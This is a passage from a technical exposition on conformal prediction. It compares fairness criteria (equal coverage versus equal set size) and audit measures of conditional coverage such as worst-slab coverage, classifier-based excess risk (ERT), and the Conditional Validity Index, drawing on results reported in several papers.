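In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with language models instead of human participants, which let them test five conformal methods on four datasets. In every dataset, benefits tended to be less equal under methods with smaller coverage gaps and more equal under methods with smaller gaps in set size. These trends rest on five methods per dataset and don't establish a cause. The language models also matched people only roughly. On BiosBias, moving from one threshold to separate ones raised the favored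 group's excess benefit from 12% to 33% among people, but only from 6.9% to 8.1% with the language model. Liu and colleagues advise against calibrating by demographic group and prefer thresholds for clusters of labels. They also recommend measuring both coverage and outcomes.

### Equal coverage and equal set size conflict

In *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that a rule cannot in general give every group both exact coverage and the same expected set size. They consider a fixed score with one threshold per group. Let q_g be the threshold that gives group g exactly 90% coverage, and let ℓ_g(t) be the group's expected set size at threshold t. This size cannot fall as t rises.

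Take an easy group e and a hard group h with q_h ≥ q_e. Assume that the hard group already has larger sets when both groups use the easy group's threshold. Then

ℓ_h(q_h) ≥ ℓ_h(q_e) > ℓ_e(q_e).

The first step holds because raising the threshold can't shrink the sets, and the second holds by assumption. The hard group therefore has larger sets when coverage is exact in both groups.

Conversely, giving both groups the same set size, somewhere between their sizes at 90% coverage, requires raising the easy group's threshold and lowering the hard group's. If the scores have positive density between the old and new thresholds, coverage rises above 90% in the easy group and falls below 90% in the hard group. Gao and colleagues also show that the change in coverage is at least the change in size times a factor that depends on how quickly coverage and size change with the threshold.

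The requirement that coverage be exact matters, because sets of equal size can give both groups at least 90% coverage. In the five-label problem, a rule that always returns the top three labels covers 100% of easy inputs and 90% of hard ones, but it includes two useless labels for every easy input.

The conflict can also be small in practice. Switching from equal coverage to equal set size changed the groups' coverage by about 2 points (root mean square) on FACET and about 0.2 points on BiosBias. Gao and colleagues do not recommend either criterion.

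### The case for equal coverage

Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, proposed equal coverage as a standard for fair prediction and anticipated the objection about interval size. In their example, which predicts how much medical care people use, a single threshold gave everyone intervals of the same length, but these covered 92.0% of non-white people and 87.1% of white people. Separate thresholds brought coverage to about 90% in both groups, with average interval lengths of 2.74 for non-white people and 3.15 for white people on a logarithmic scale.

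Romano and colleagues accept that such a difference may reflect unfairness, for example if researchers chose measurements that predict well for only one group. But they attribute the unfairness to the data or the model and want the interval to reveal it, writing that "we do not want to mask this differential in information". A long interval shows the decision maker that the model's predictions for this group are imprecise, which is a reason to collect more data. They wrote this before the experiments with human participants, so it does not directly address those results.

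On this view, every group should get the stated 90% coverage, whatever the size of its sets. Method C gives everyone two labels, so it satisfies equal set size, but it gives every hard patient less than 90% coverage. Those patients cannot see that their coverage is too low, whereas a doctor can see that a set of three labels is less informative than a set of one.

When coverage falls below the stated level, the harm depends on how people use the sets. Participants in the experiments had to pick one label and could choose one outside the set, so they could still answer correctly when the set missed the right label. A doctor who uses the set to rule out diseases relies directly on coverage, and none of these experiments tested that kind of use.

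Equal interval length is also a flawed target, because a method can give every group shorter, more informative intervals and still increase the difference between groups. Romano and colleagues also built intervals from estimated quantiles instead of a predicted mean. At the same 90% coverage, average length fell from 2.74 to 2.53 for non-white people and from 3.15 to 3.10 for white people, but the difference between the two groups grew from 0.41 to 0.58.

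## Coverage in the worst region found by search

An analyst who compares coverage across listed groups will miss low coverage in a group that is not on the list. In *Knowing what you know*, Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi (2020) therefore search the test data for the region with the lowest coverage. Their measure, *worst-slab coverage* (WSC), requires only the inputs and the coverage indicators, so the analyst doesn't have to guess beforehand which patients are at risk.

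### Searching the slabs

A slab is the region between two parallel planes. For inputs with d measurements, choose a direction v (a list of d weights) and two limits a < b. The slab contains every input x with

a ≤ v·x ≤ b,

where v·x is the weighted sum of the measurements. If all the weight is on age, the slab is an age band, such as patients between 60 and 70. If age and blood pressure have equal weight, it contains the patients whose total of the two lies in a certain range.

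WSC is the lowest coverage in any slab that contains at least a share δ of the test cases:

WSC = min over v in V and a < b of ( coverage among test cases with a ≤ v·x ≤ b ).

Here V is the set of directions searched. As with any group of inputs, true coverage below 90% in a slab refutes conditional coverage.

The search has four steps.

1. Draw a direction v at random and compute v·x for every test case.
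2. Sort the cases by v·x. Their coverage indicators now form a sequence of zeros and ones, and each slab in this direction is a run of consecutive entries.
3. Among all runs with at least δn entries, find the one with the lowest average.
4. Repeat for many directions and keep the lowest result. Cauchois and colleagues use 1,000.

With 1,000 test cases and δ = 0.1, each direction has 406,351 runs of at least 100 cases. Most of them can be ignored, because any run of 200 or more cases splits into two runs of at least 100, and one of these has coverage no higher than that of the whole run. Cauchois and colleagues use an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of test cases.

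δ determines how small a failing region the search can isolate. In the earlier example, patients under 25 make up 5% of the population and have 50% coverage, while everyone else has 92.1%. If δ is larger than 0.05, the slab must also include older patients, which raises its coverage.

| δ | True worst-slab coverage | Smallest slab with 1,000 test cases | Standard error at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
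| 0.05 | 50% | 50 cases | 4.2 points |
| 0.1 | 71% | 100 cases | 3.0 points |
| 0.2 | 82% | 200 cases | 2.1 points |

Cauchois and colleagues set δ to 0.2, and *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* sets it to 0.1. Lowering δ can lower WSC but cannot raise it, so WSC values computed with different δ are not comparable.

### Why slabs

A search over every group of share δ would not be useful, because it would pick out the missed cases. Similarly, no useful method can guarantee coverage in every such group.

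Slabs are simple enough to avoid this. Cauchois and colleagues prove that if the rule is fixed before the test data arrive, then with probability at least 1−e^(−t), measured and true coverage differ in every sufficiently large slab at once by at most

C √( (min{d, log|V|} · log n + t) / (δn) ).

Here |V| is the number of directions and C is an unspecified constant. The smallest permitted slab contains δn cases, and the other factors account for searching many slabs. The proof bounds the error in the share of cases that lie in the slab and in the share that both lie in the slab and are covered. Coverage is the second share divided by the first.

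Ignoring the logarithm, halving this error takes four times as much data, regardless of the number of measurements. But for coverage at single inputs, the amount of data needed grows steeply with the number of measurements.

The bound is still loose at ordinary sample sizes. With eight measurements, δ = 0.1, C = 1 and t left out, it is 62 percentage points for 1,500 test cases and 13 points for 50,000.

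### The lowest of many measurements is too low

Suppose an analyst divides 10,000 test cases into 100 regions of 100 cases each, and true coverage is exactly 90% in every region. Measured coverage in a region has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The lowest of the 100 measurements is about 82% on average, and it is 83% or less about seven times in eight. New cases from the region with the lowest measurement would still have 90% coverage on average.

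Braun and colleagues compare this effect to overfitting. The expected value of a minimum is at most the minimum of the expected values, and it is strictly lower if chance affects which slab is worst. WSC therefore falls below the target on average even under perfect conditional coverage. They confirmed this by simulating indicators that were independent of the inputs, with an 80% target and δ = 0.1. Average WSC fell as the number of measurements grew.

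The effect is large in their simulation with eight measurements, only one of which affects the noise. With 1,500 test cases and a 90% target, WSC was 74.0% for the constant-width intervals and 79.0% for the exact ones. The value for the constant-width intervals is close to their true worst-slab coverage of about 72%. But the exact intervals have 90% coverage in every slab, so their value is 11 points too low.

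Braun and colleagues also plotted WSC for test sets of 1,000 to 100,000 cases. It was still unreliable at 5,000 cases, and at 50,000 it had not settled at 90% for the exact intervals. Such slow progress is plausible given the square root in the bound. If the 11-point shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, it is still about 6 points at 5,000 cases and 2 points at 50,000, and it falls below one point at roughly 180,000.

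### Finding the slab on one part of the data and measuring it on another

*Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* removes the bias by splitting the test data. The analyst searches for the worst slab in one part, for example 25% of the cases, and measures coverage in that slab on the rest. Because the remaining cases were not used to choose the slab, expected coverage in it is 90% if the rule has exact conditional coverage, however poor the search was.

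In the paper's simulation, which had ten measurements and 5,000 test cases, coverage in the chosen slab was close to 90% when the APS score used the true label probabilities. Coverage was clearly lower for two competing methods.

Splitting the test set makes both the search and the coverage measurement less precise. With 1,500 test cases, δ = 0.1 and 25% of the cases used for the search, the search may choose a slab based on only 38 cases. About 112 of the remaining cases fall in a slab that holds 10% of the data, so measured coverage has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. An even split raises the 38 cases to 75, but it also raises the standard error to 3.5 points.

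Splitting the data also makes the search more likely to pick the wrong region. Suppose one of the 100 regions above has 80% coverage and the others have 90%. A search that uses all 100 cases per region picks the bad one about 66% of the time. With only 50 cases per region, it picks the bad one about 37% of the time, and otherwise the analyst measures a region that has 90% coverage. The split version therefore tends to understate failures, whereas the plain minimum tends to exaggerate them.

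An analyst can also keep all the cases and change the benchmark. If local coverage is exactly 90% everywhere, the indicators are independent random draws that equal 1 with probability 0.9. The analyst can simulate several hundred sets of these draws for the actual test inputs, run the same search on each set, and record how low WSC gets by chance. In Braun and colleagues' simulation, the exact intervals provide this benchmark, with a mean WSC of 79.0% and a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The 74.0% for the constant-width intervals is 3.6 standard deviations lower, so even 1,500 cases contain clear evidence of a failure. This comparison tests conditional coverage but does not give an unbiased estimate of coverage in the slab.

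Papers differ in whether they search for the worst region and measure its coverage on separate data. *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction with Approximate Conditional Validity* (2024) uses the 25/75 split. *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (2025) and *Colorful Pinball* (2025) also use separate subsets, and *TabReliBench* (2026), a benchmark of models for tabular data, uses two halves. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* describes both versions and labels the one without a split "biased".

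Other papers, including *Generative Conformal Prediction with Optimized Coverage Allocation* (2024) and *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026), define WSC as the plain minimum and mention no split in the definition. So does *Metrics for Conditional Conformal Prediction*, the documentation of MAPIE, a Python library that uses Braun and colleagues' package for the search. According to the documentation, values well below the target reveal a slab with undercoverage. A user who followed this advice would wrongly report 11 points of undercoverage for the exact intervals.

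### Failures that slabs miss

A slab has flat, parallel sides, so it fits a curved or scattered failing region poorly. If hard and easy inputs alternate like the squares of a fine checkerboard, every large slab contains about half of each, and Method A has about 90% coverage in all of them. Large slabs average over the billion scattered cells of world 2 in the same way.

Random directions may also fail to line up with a region that a slab could isolate. The following table gives the lowest true coverage that a search with 1,000 random directions can typically find for Method A, with δ = 0.1 and no sampling noise. The measurements are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. In both populations, the hard half has 80% coverage. It consists of the inputs whose first measurement is above average in one population, and the inputs farthest from the center in the other.

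| Number of measurements | Angle between the first measurement's axis and the nearest direction searched | Worst slab, first measurement above average | Worst slab, far from the center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | below 0.1° | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 25° | 80% | 85% |
| 20 | 47° | 81% | 87% |
| 100 | 71° | 85% | 89% |
| 2,048 | 86° | 89% | 90% |

With two measurements, the search finds both failures. With 2,048 measurements, the number of image features in one of Cauchois and colleagues' experiments, even the nearest direction searched is almost perpendicular to the right one, and the failures nearly disappear from the results. Searching more directions would help only in the population with a flat boundary, because in the other all directions are equivalent and no slab isolates the hard inputs. Real measurements are often correlated, which can make the search easier than it is in the table.

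Adding measurements therefore makes real failures harder to find and, in Braun and colleagues' simulations, also produces larger false ones. If the number of directions stays at 1,000, the bound on sampling error stops growing at around ten measurements, because log|V|, the logarithm of the number of directions, then replaces d, the number of measurements. But the angles between the searched directions and the direction of the real failure keep getting worse as measurements are added.

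*TabReliBench* searches one feature at a time instead of using random directions. This would find the failure in the first population for any number of measurements, but it can miss a failure that depends on a combination of features, such as high age together with low weight.

Braun and colleagues also note that WSC does not adapt well to categorical inputs. If a hospital codes four blood groups as 1 to 4, a slab on that number can contain groups 1 and 2, but it cannot contain groups 1 and 3 without also containing group 2. Giving each blood group its own yes-or-no column removes this arbitrary order, but a random direction then mixes these columns with all the others and rarely isolates one group. Units also affect the search, because a measurement that varies over thousands of units dominates nearly every random direction when the rest vary over only a few. Analysts should therefore put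 the measurements on a common scale first.

### When to report the worst region

A worst-region figure is useful when a severe failure in a small group matters more than the average deviation. For the patients under 25, the weighted coverage gap is only 0.04, but a search over age bands with δ = 0.05 can find their 50% coverage, even if nobody thought to list young patients as a group. Before acting on the result, the hospital should measure coverage in the same band on new cases.

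WSC is also useful for comparing methods on the same test cases with the same δ and directions, because the search is then the same for every method. Cauchois and colleagues compared methods this way on photographs that can each show several of 20 kinds of object. For most directions, methods that modeled which objects appear together had higher worst-slab coverage than a simpler method, but one of these more complex methods returned sets too large to be informative.

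To interpret the figure, readers need to know δ, the directions searched, whether the analyst split the data, and how many cases the final measurement used. With split data, a result of 84% from 112 cases has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, so it is compatible with 90%. The same result from 1,000 cases is strong evidence of undercoverage in that slab. A result near 90% is weaker evidence that conditional coverage holds. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* cautions that adequate coverage in the chosen slab does not imply conditional coverage elsewhere, so its experiments also measure coverage for given values of single features.

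## Training a classifier to predict coverage

A slab search can isolate only regions with flat, parallel sides, and without a data split its result is the lowest of many noisy measurements. Braun and colleagues instead train a classifier h to estimate, from the input x, the probability that the coverage indicator Z equals 1. If local coverage is 90% everywhere, x carries no information about Z, and no classifier can predict Z better than the constant 0.9. The classifier's advantage over this constant, measured on cases it was not trained on, is the *excess risk of the target coverage*, or ERT.

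### Why the advantage is a lower bound

The comparison needs a loss ℓ(q, z), which is the penalty for predicting probability q when the outcome is z. A loss is *proper* if predicting the true probability p always gives the lowest expected loss. Absolute error |q − z| is not proper. If p = 0.8, its expected value is 0.8 − 0.6q, which is lowest at q = 1, so it rewards exaggeration. Squared error is proper, because its expected value is

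(q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest at q = p.

The ERT of a classifier h is its average saving compared with the constant:

ERT(h) = E[ ℓ(0.9, Z) ] − E[ ℓ(h(X), Z) ].

With squared error, the terms p(1 − p) cancel, which leaves

ERT(h) = E[ (p(X) − 0.9)² ] − E[ (p(X) − h(X))² ].

The first term is the quantity of interest, the mean squared deviation of local coverage from the target. The second is the classifier's mean squared error, which can't be negative. Apart from sampling noise, a poor classifier therefore makes the ERT too low, possibly negative, but never too high.

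Braun and colleagues extend this to any measure of deviation f(p(x)) where f is convex and has a minimum of zero at 0.9. The tangent to f at h(x) lies on or below the curve, so its height at p(x), which is f(h) + (p − h)f′(h), is at most f(p(x)). The analyst doesn't know p, but Z has mean p at each input, so replacing p with Z in this expression leaves the average unchanged.

For the absolute deviation f(q) = |q − 0.9|, this gives the L1-ERT:

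L1-ERT(h) = E[ sign(h(X) − 0.9) · (Z − 0.9) ].

The sign is 1 if h(X) is above 0.9, −1 if it is below 0.9 and 0 if it equals 0.9. The L1-ERT is at most E|p(X) − 0.9|, the average distance between local coverage and the target.

The formula is the average profit from bets on whether the set contains the true answer. Where h is above 0.9, the analyst bets that it does, winning 0.1 if right and losing 0.9 if wrong. Where h is below 0.9, the analyst bets that it doesn't, winning 0.9 if right and losing 0.1 if wrong. If local coverage is exactly 90% everywhere, every bet is fair, so no choice of bets makes a profit on average. The L1-ERT is also the left side of the weighted equation that Gibbs, Cherian and Candès used, with the weight w(x) = sign(h(x) − 0.9). Their method enforces the equation for weights chosen in advance, whereas here the analyst looks for a weight that violates it.

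### The value for the three methods

A classifier that distinguishes hard inputs from easy ones predicts coverage above 0.9 for Method A's easy half and below 0.9 for its hard half. Bets on easy inputs always win 0.1. Bets on hard inputs win 0.9 with probability 0.2 and lose 0.1 with probability 0.8, which averages 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10. The L1-ERT is therefore 0.10, which matches the 10-percentage-point gap between local coverage and the target at every input.

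Method C also gets 0.10, even though all its sets are the same size, because the classifier uses the input and not the set. Method B gets 0.05, all of which comes from covering easy inputs too often. The trivial rule gets zero, as it did for CovGap.

For a rule with 90% marginal coverage, the average deviation is at most 0.18. It reaches this value if the rule always covers nine tenths of the inputs and never covers the rest.

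Method B's L1-ERT could never reach zero unless the method left out labels that are certain. For such cases, Braun and colleagues allow the target coverage to vary with the input. With a target of 100% for easy inputs and 90% for hard ones, Method B's L1-ERT is zero.

### Separating undercoverage from overcoverage

With a 90% target, the analyst can measure overcoverage alone by raising every prediction below 0.9 to 0.9 before computing the ERT, and undercoverage alone by lowering every prediction above 0.9 to 0.9. The two results add up to the full ERT. Braun and colleagues checked this by testing intervals with exactly 90% coverage against a target of 80%. As expected, the overcoverage part was about 0.10 and the undercoverage part was about zero.

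Splitting the L1-ERT into overcoverage and undercoverage parts adds little, because the two parts are nearly equal for any rule that meets its marginal target. If h is never exactly 0.9, the overcoverage part minus the undercoverage part equals measured marginal coverage minus 0.9, which is close to zero for such a rule. For Method A, both parts are 0.05.

The squared version is more informative. In the earlier example, where patients under 25 have only 50% coverage, both L1 parts are 0.02, but the squared undercoverage part is 0.008 and the squared overcoverage part is 0.0004. This difference shows that the shortfall is concentrated in a few patients.

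### Held-out cases and the margin of error

A classifier must not be tested on its own training cases. If it had memorized which cases were covered, it would win every bet, and the L1-ERT would be 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 even for a rule with perfect conditional coverage. Braun and colleagues use cross-validation to avoid this:

1. Divide the test cases at random into k parts of about equal size, for example five.
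2. For each part, train a classifier on the other parts.
3. For each case in the part left out, compute the loss of the constant 0.9 minus the loss of this classifier.
4. Average these differences over all test cases.

With 1,500 cases, each of five classifiers trains on 1,200 and predicts the other 300, so every case contributes once to the result. Braun and colleagues state on their conference poster that the lower bound holds in expectation, so a single estimate can exceed the true violation by chance.

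A single split into training and held-out cases allows a stronger statement. Suppose an analyst trains h on one batch and computes the L1-ERT on 1,500 other cases. Each case contributes a number between −0.9 and 0.9, a range of 1.8. By Hoeffding's inequality, subtracting

1.8 × √( ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 1,500) ) ≈ 0.057

from the estimate gives a lower bound on the true violation with 95% confidence. An estimate of 0.091 would thus establish an average deviation of at least 0.034, for any distribution and any classifier.

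This margin is cautious. The individual contributions typically have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the standard error is about 0.008, and a normal approximation reduces the margin to 0.013. Neither calculation applies directly to cross-validation, where each case is used to train some classifiers and to test another. There is also no corresponding upper bound, because test data can refute conditional coverage but not confirm it.

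### All the measures on the same data

Braun and colleagues compared the L1-ERT with the older measures in the same eight-measurement simulation that showed the weaknesses of CovGap and worst-slab coverage. The answer's standard deviation is 0.5 + |x₁| + x₁², where x₁ is the first measurement and lies between −1 and 1, so the constant-width intervals cover the answer too often when x₁ is near 0 and too rarely when it is near −1 or 1. The table shows the results for 1,500 test cases.

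| Measure | Constant-width intervals | Exact intervals | Separates the two rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average deviation | 0.098 | 0 | |
| L1-ERT | 0.091 | −0.005 | Yes |
| L2-ERT (squared deviation) | 0.009 | 0.000 | Yes |
| CovGap, k-means clusters | 0.016 | 0.014 | No |
| Coverage in the worst cluster | 0.868 | 0.881 | No |
| Worst-slab coverage | 0.740 | 0.790 | Indicates failure in both |
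| Groups formed by the outcome | 0.341 | 0.186 | Indicates failure in both |
| Groups formed by set size | 0.004 | 0.013 | No |
| HSIC of size and coverage | 0.000 | 0.000 | No |
| Correlation of size and coverage | 0.000 | 0.019 | No |

The L1-ERT recovers most of the true deviation for the first rule. For the second rule it is −0.005, which is within the noise (standard deviation 0.009). The L2-ERT looks small only because it is in squared units; its square root is about 0.095.

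A classifier can learn from Z which of the eight measurements matters, whereas k-means weights them all equally. The simulation favors the classifier because the coverage failure depends on a single measurement. In a harder version, the standard deviation jumps from 0.5 to 1.5 in ten narrow bands of that measurement, which together contain a fifth of the inputs. Constant-width intervals with 90% marginal coverage cover about 57% of outcomes inside the bands and 98% outside. With 3,000 test cases, LightGBM, a fast method that combines many small decision trees, followed these drops closely, while clusters missed them. Neither simulation tests a failure that depends on several measurements jointly.

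### A value near zero may mean a weak classifier

An L1-ERT near zero may mean either that local coverage is close to the target or that the classifier failed to learn where the two differ.

A classifier can miss part of a coverage failure, as the modified population from earlier shows. Method B covers 100% of easy inputs, 100% of one kind of hard input and 80% of the other kind, so local coverage is 10 points off the 90% target everywhere. A classifier that can distinguish only easy from hard inputs detects the deviation on the easy half but none on the hard half, where coverage averages 90%. The resulting L1-ERT is 0.05 instead of 0.10, and all of it comes from overcoverage, so the undercoverage goes undetected.

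In world 2, which has a billion cells, the true deviation is about 0.18, the highest possible value. But if a classifier is trained on 1,000 cases, almost certainly none of them comes from the same cell as a new case, so the classifier's expected profit is practically zero.

Braun and colleagues measured how much the choice of classifier matters on eight real regression datasets from TabArena, a benchmark for tabular data. They fitted a model on 40% of each dataset, calibrated constant-width intervals on 10%, and used up to 50% for testing. The table shows each classifier's estimate as a percentage of the highest estimate from any classifier on the same dataset, averaged over datasets and test-set sizes.

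| Classifier | L1-ERT | L2-ERT | Seconds per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL (pretrained network, on a GPU) | 72.7% | 54.0% | 16.0 |
| CatBoost | 70.3% | 49.0% | 20.2 |
| LightGBM | 68.9% | 46.4% | 2.4 |
| Random forest | 67.3% | 36.9% | 4.4 |
| Average within k-means clusters | 33.7% | 10.5% | 0.2 |

Clusters, which CovGap uses, recovered about half as much as LightGBM. Braun and colleagues recommend LightGBM as the default because it is fast and nearly as good as the best classifier. The percentages don't measure how much of the true violation any classifier detected, since nobody knows the true violation on real data. The highest estimate is only a lower bound, and chance may have raised it.

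The L1-ERT is easier to estimate than the L2-ERT because the classifier only has to predict whether the probability of coverage is above or below 0.9, not its exact value. In a simulation with one measurement and intervals from estimated quantiles, the L1-ERT was 0.015 while the L2-ERT was slightly negative. Braun and colleagues therefore make the L1-ERT their default.

Logarithmic loss is even riskier. Predicting 99.9% coverage for a case that turns out to be a miss gives a loss of 6.9, compared with 2.3 for the constant 90%. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, the ERT with this loss was −0.26 for sets based on cumulative probabilities, as in APS. The true value cannot be negative, but the estimate was because the classifier predicted worse than the constant. On the CIFAR-100 photographs, LAC looked better than the cumulative score by L1-ERT (0.007 against 0.041) but worse with logarithmic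 loss (0.409 against 0.191). Braun and colleagues attribute this to LAC's empty sets, because logarithmic loss gives heavy weight to their zero coverage.

An analyst who gets a value near zero can try a stronger classifier or more test cases. If the estimate keeps rising as cases are added, the classifier has probably not yet learned the whole pattern. But reporting the highest of several estimates biases the result upward, just as picking the worst slab biases coverage downward. With ten classifiers and a single split, the Hoeffding margin must grow from 0.057 to 0.076 to account for picking the highest estimate. Choosing the classifier using only the training cases keeps the margin at 0.057.

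### Violation against set size

Braun and colleagues also used the L1-ERT to compare 13 conformal methods on 12 regression datasets, six of which have several outputs. They trained on 60% of each dataset, calibrated on 10% and tested on 30%, and used a newer version of TabICL as the classifier. The table shows three of the methods on the six single-output datasets. Each entry gives the L1-ERT, followed by the average prediction set size.

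| Dataset | Constant width | Scaled by local noise | One threshold on estimated density |
|---|---|---|---|
| ailerons | 0.046, 1.39 | 0.018, 1.35 | 0.049, 1.21 |
| bank8FM | 0.098, 0.81 | 0.014, 0.91 | 0.045, 0.77 |
| cpu_act | 0.096, 1.14 | 0.037, 1.13 | 0.039, 0.97 |
| house_8L | 0.058, 1.63 | 0.022, 1.62 | 0.040, 1.35 |
| miami | 0.084, 0.98 | 0.033, 0.87 | 0.043, 0.88 |
| sulfur | 0.053, 1.49 | 0.047, 1.43 | 0.045, 1.48 |

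Scaling by the local noise lowered the estimated violation on all six datasets and noticeably lengthened the intervals only on bank8FM. More even coverage therefore doesn't always require longer intervals, at least compared with a crude score that gives every interval the same width.

The third method applies one threshold to the estimated density, which would give the smallest average set size if the density were exact. On four datasets it produced clearly smaller sets than noise scaling, but its estimated violation was higher on all four. The five-label problem shows the same conflict between average size and conditional coverage. Part of the difference may also arise because the two methods use different fitted models.

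With several outputs, better conditional coverage can come with much larger prediction sets. On the taxi dataset, noise scaling reduced the L1-ERT from 0.027 to 0.007 but increased the reported set size from 1.89 to 3.32. Braun and colleagues conclude that better conditional coverage often, but not always, comes with larger sets.

Each L1-ERT is a lower bound on the true violation, so ranking methods by L1-ERT may not rank them by the size of their violations. A method whose coverage varies in a simple pattern can get a higher L1-ERT than one with a larger but more complex violation. Small differences in L1-ERT are therefore weak evidence about which method has the larger violation, even when sampling noise is low.

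### Averaging the estimated deviations directly

*Conformal Prediction Assessment* also trains a classifier on the coverage indicators but uses its output differently. The procedure splits the data in half, builds the conformal rule on one half and trains the classifier on the other. It then adjusts the classifier's probabilities by isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve from predicted probabilities to observed frequencies. The result is an estimate η̂(x) of local coverage, and the *Conditional Validity Index* (CVI) is its average distance from the target:

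CVI = (1/n) Σ |η̂(Xᵢ) − 0.9|.

The sum is over the n cases in the second half, which were also used to train the classifier. Summing only the shortfalls or only the excesses gives separate figures for undercoverage and overcoverage. A companion plot shows the estimates from lowest to highest, and a sharp drop at the left end indicates a small group with very low coverage.

The CVI and the L1-ERT estimate the same kind of quantity, but they respond differently to errors in η̂. Suppose a rule has exactly 90% coverage everywhere and η̂ is wrong by 5 percentage points at every input, too high for half of them and too low for the rest. The CVI is then 0.05, because it counts the absolute difference between η̂ and 0.9 as a deviation in coverage even when it is an estimation error. The L1-ERT on held-out cases is zero on average, because the direction of the error does not predict which cases are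 covered. A classifier that always predicts 0.9 gives zero on both measures, whatever the true coverage. The CVI can therefore be too high or too low, while the held-out L1-ERT can be too high only by chance.

The size of this effect depends on how accurate η̂ is. In one of the paper's simulations, with 50 measurements and 500 evaluation cases, the average absolute error was 0.024. The same error with a perfect rule would give a CVI of 0.024. The paper also reports small errors with up to 200 measurements, but in those cases a one-dimensional smoother estimated coverage from the single measurement that mattered. An analyst with real data would first have to find that measurement.

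The paper proves that the CVI approaches the true average deviation as the data grow, under two conditions. The classifier's largest error over all inputs must shrink to zero, and the local coverage of the conformal method must settle into a fixed pattern as its training sample grows. Test data cannot verify the first condition, which fails in world 2. The paper acknowledges that estimating local coverage can be as hard as learning the full distribution of the answer at each input, but argues that it is often easier in practice. For example, if a model predicts the mean correctly and its errors have the same distribution at every input, constant-width intervals have constant coverage, however complicated the mean is.

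On nine real datasets, the average gap between predicted coverage and observed frequencies was typically below one percentage point. The paper's appendix points out that a constant prediction equal to marginal coverage would match the frequencies perfectly without finding any differences between inputs, so a small gap is limited evidence that the classifier finds them.

### Choosing between methods

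The CVI's main use is to choose among conformal methods. CC-Select computes the index for each candidate on five random splits, picks the method with the lowest average and retrains it on all the data. The index can rank methods well even when estimation error makes it too high, if the error is about the same for every candidate.

The paper tested the ranking on nine methods in four simulated populations with 2,000 cases each, where the true local coverage is known. The rank correlation between the CVI ranking and the true ranking, with more weight on pairs with larger true differences, was between 0.78 and 0.90. The three methods with the lowest CVI overlapped with the three truly best by 58% to 92%, and the overlap was lowest where several methods were almost equally good.

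The ranking became much worse in a nonlinear population when the classifier was a logistic regression, which could not represent where coverage was low. The paper recommends at least 400 evaluation cases, but this figure comes from a single type of population. The correlation in that population had only passed 0.5 with 1,000 cases in total, 500 of them for evaluation, so 400 is a bare minimum.

The estimates can guide improvements, as in an example with hourly bicycle rentals. Constant-width intervals had marginal coverage near 90%, but their estimated coverage was well below that during rush hours, when rentals vary most. Either scaling the intervals by the local noise or basing them on estimated quantiles reduced this undercoverage, and the quantile version had the lowest CVI. Such comparisons should also consider set size, because CVI alone would favor the trivial rule.

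### Audit models that repair the sets

An analyst can use a model that predicts where a rule is unreliable to change the sets. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) describes an early version of this approach that doesn't require training a classifier to predict coverage. It represents each input by the underlying classifier's highest label probability and a trust score. The trust score is the distance from the input to the nearest training example of any class other than the predicted one, divided by the distance to the nearest example of the predicted class. A low trust score together with a high probability suggests that the classifier is confidently wrong, which is when standard sets most often miss the true label.

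Kaur and colleagues let the threshold depend on these two numbers. In tests on ImageNet, the scene collection Places365, and versions of both with many rare classes, coverage generally became more even across classes and other groups. On photographs of skin conditions, coverage also improved across skin types, although the method had no information about skin type.

Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, train a separate *audit model* for the same purpose. Their setting is an old classifier that now faces a changed population, with only a small number of new labelled cases. They use some of these cases to train the audit model, which predicts whether the old classifier's top guess is correct, and the rest for calibration. They propose two ways to use its output r̂(x):

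- With two possible labels, the predicted label gets the probability r̂(x) and the other label gets 1 − r̂(x). Ordinary split conformal prediction then uses these probabilities in place of the old ones. A related rule handles more labels.
- The old scores stay as they are, but the threshold varies between groups of inputs with r̂(x) below or above cut-offs such as 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès sets these thresholds.

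Both versions guarantee marginal coverage, and the second also guarantees coverage in each group that the audit model defines. For groups defined by the true probability of a correct guess, the guarantee weakens as the audit model makes more mistakes. If such a group contains 20% of the inputs and the audit model puts 2% of all inputs on the wrong side of the cut-off, then with a 90% target the guaranteed coverage in the group falls by 1.1 × 0.02/0.2 = 11 points, to 79%.

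In the five-label problem, the top guess is always right for easy inputs and right half the time for hard ones. A perfect audit model with a cut-off of 0.7 therefore separates the easy inputs from the hard ones, and the second version reproduces Method B.

Zhou and colleagues tested their method on detecting tumors in tissue images from Camelyon17. The old classifier was trained on images from one hospital, and a tenth of the new images came from another. With 200 to 2,000 new labelled images, standard sets undercovered the images on which the classifier was unreliable, and retraining the classifier produced overly large sets. The audit model raised coverage on the unreliable images and kept the sets about as small as the standard ones. Zhou and colleagues say the main limitation is that a good audit model is hard to train with very little data, especially since some of that data must be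 kept for calibration.

An audit model that predicts whether the top guess is correct can also miss differences in coverage. Suppose one input has two labels with probability 0.5 each, and another has the usual hard probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04. The top guess is right half the time for both, so even a perfect audit model gives them the same value. But Method A covers the first input 100% of the time and the second only 80%. A classifier trained on Z can separate them with enough data.

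After a repair of either kind, the analyst needs new test cases to measure coverage. A classifier trained on the old cases may have learned chance patterns as well as real ones, and the coverage of prediction sets adjusted to fit those patterns will look better on the old cases than on new ones.
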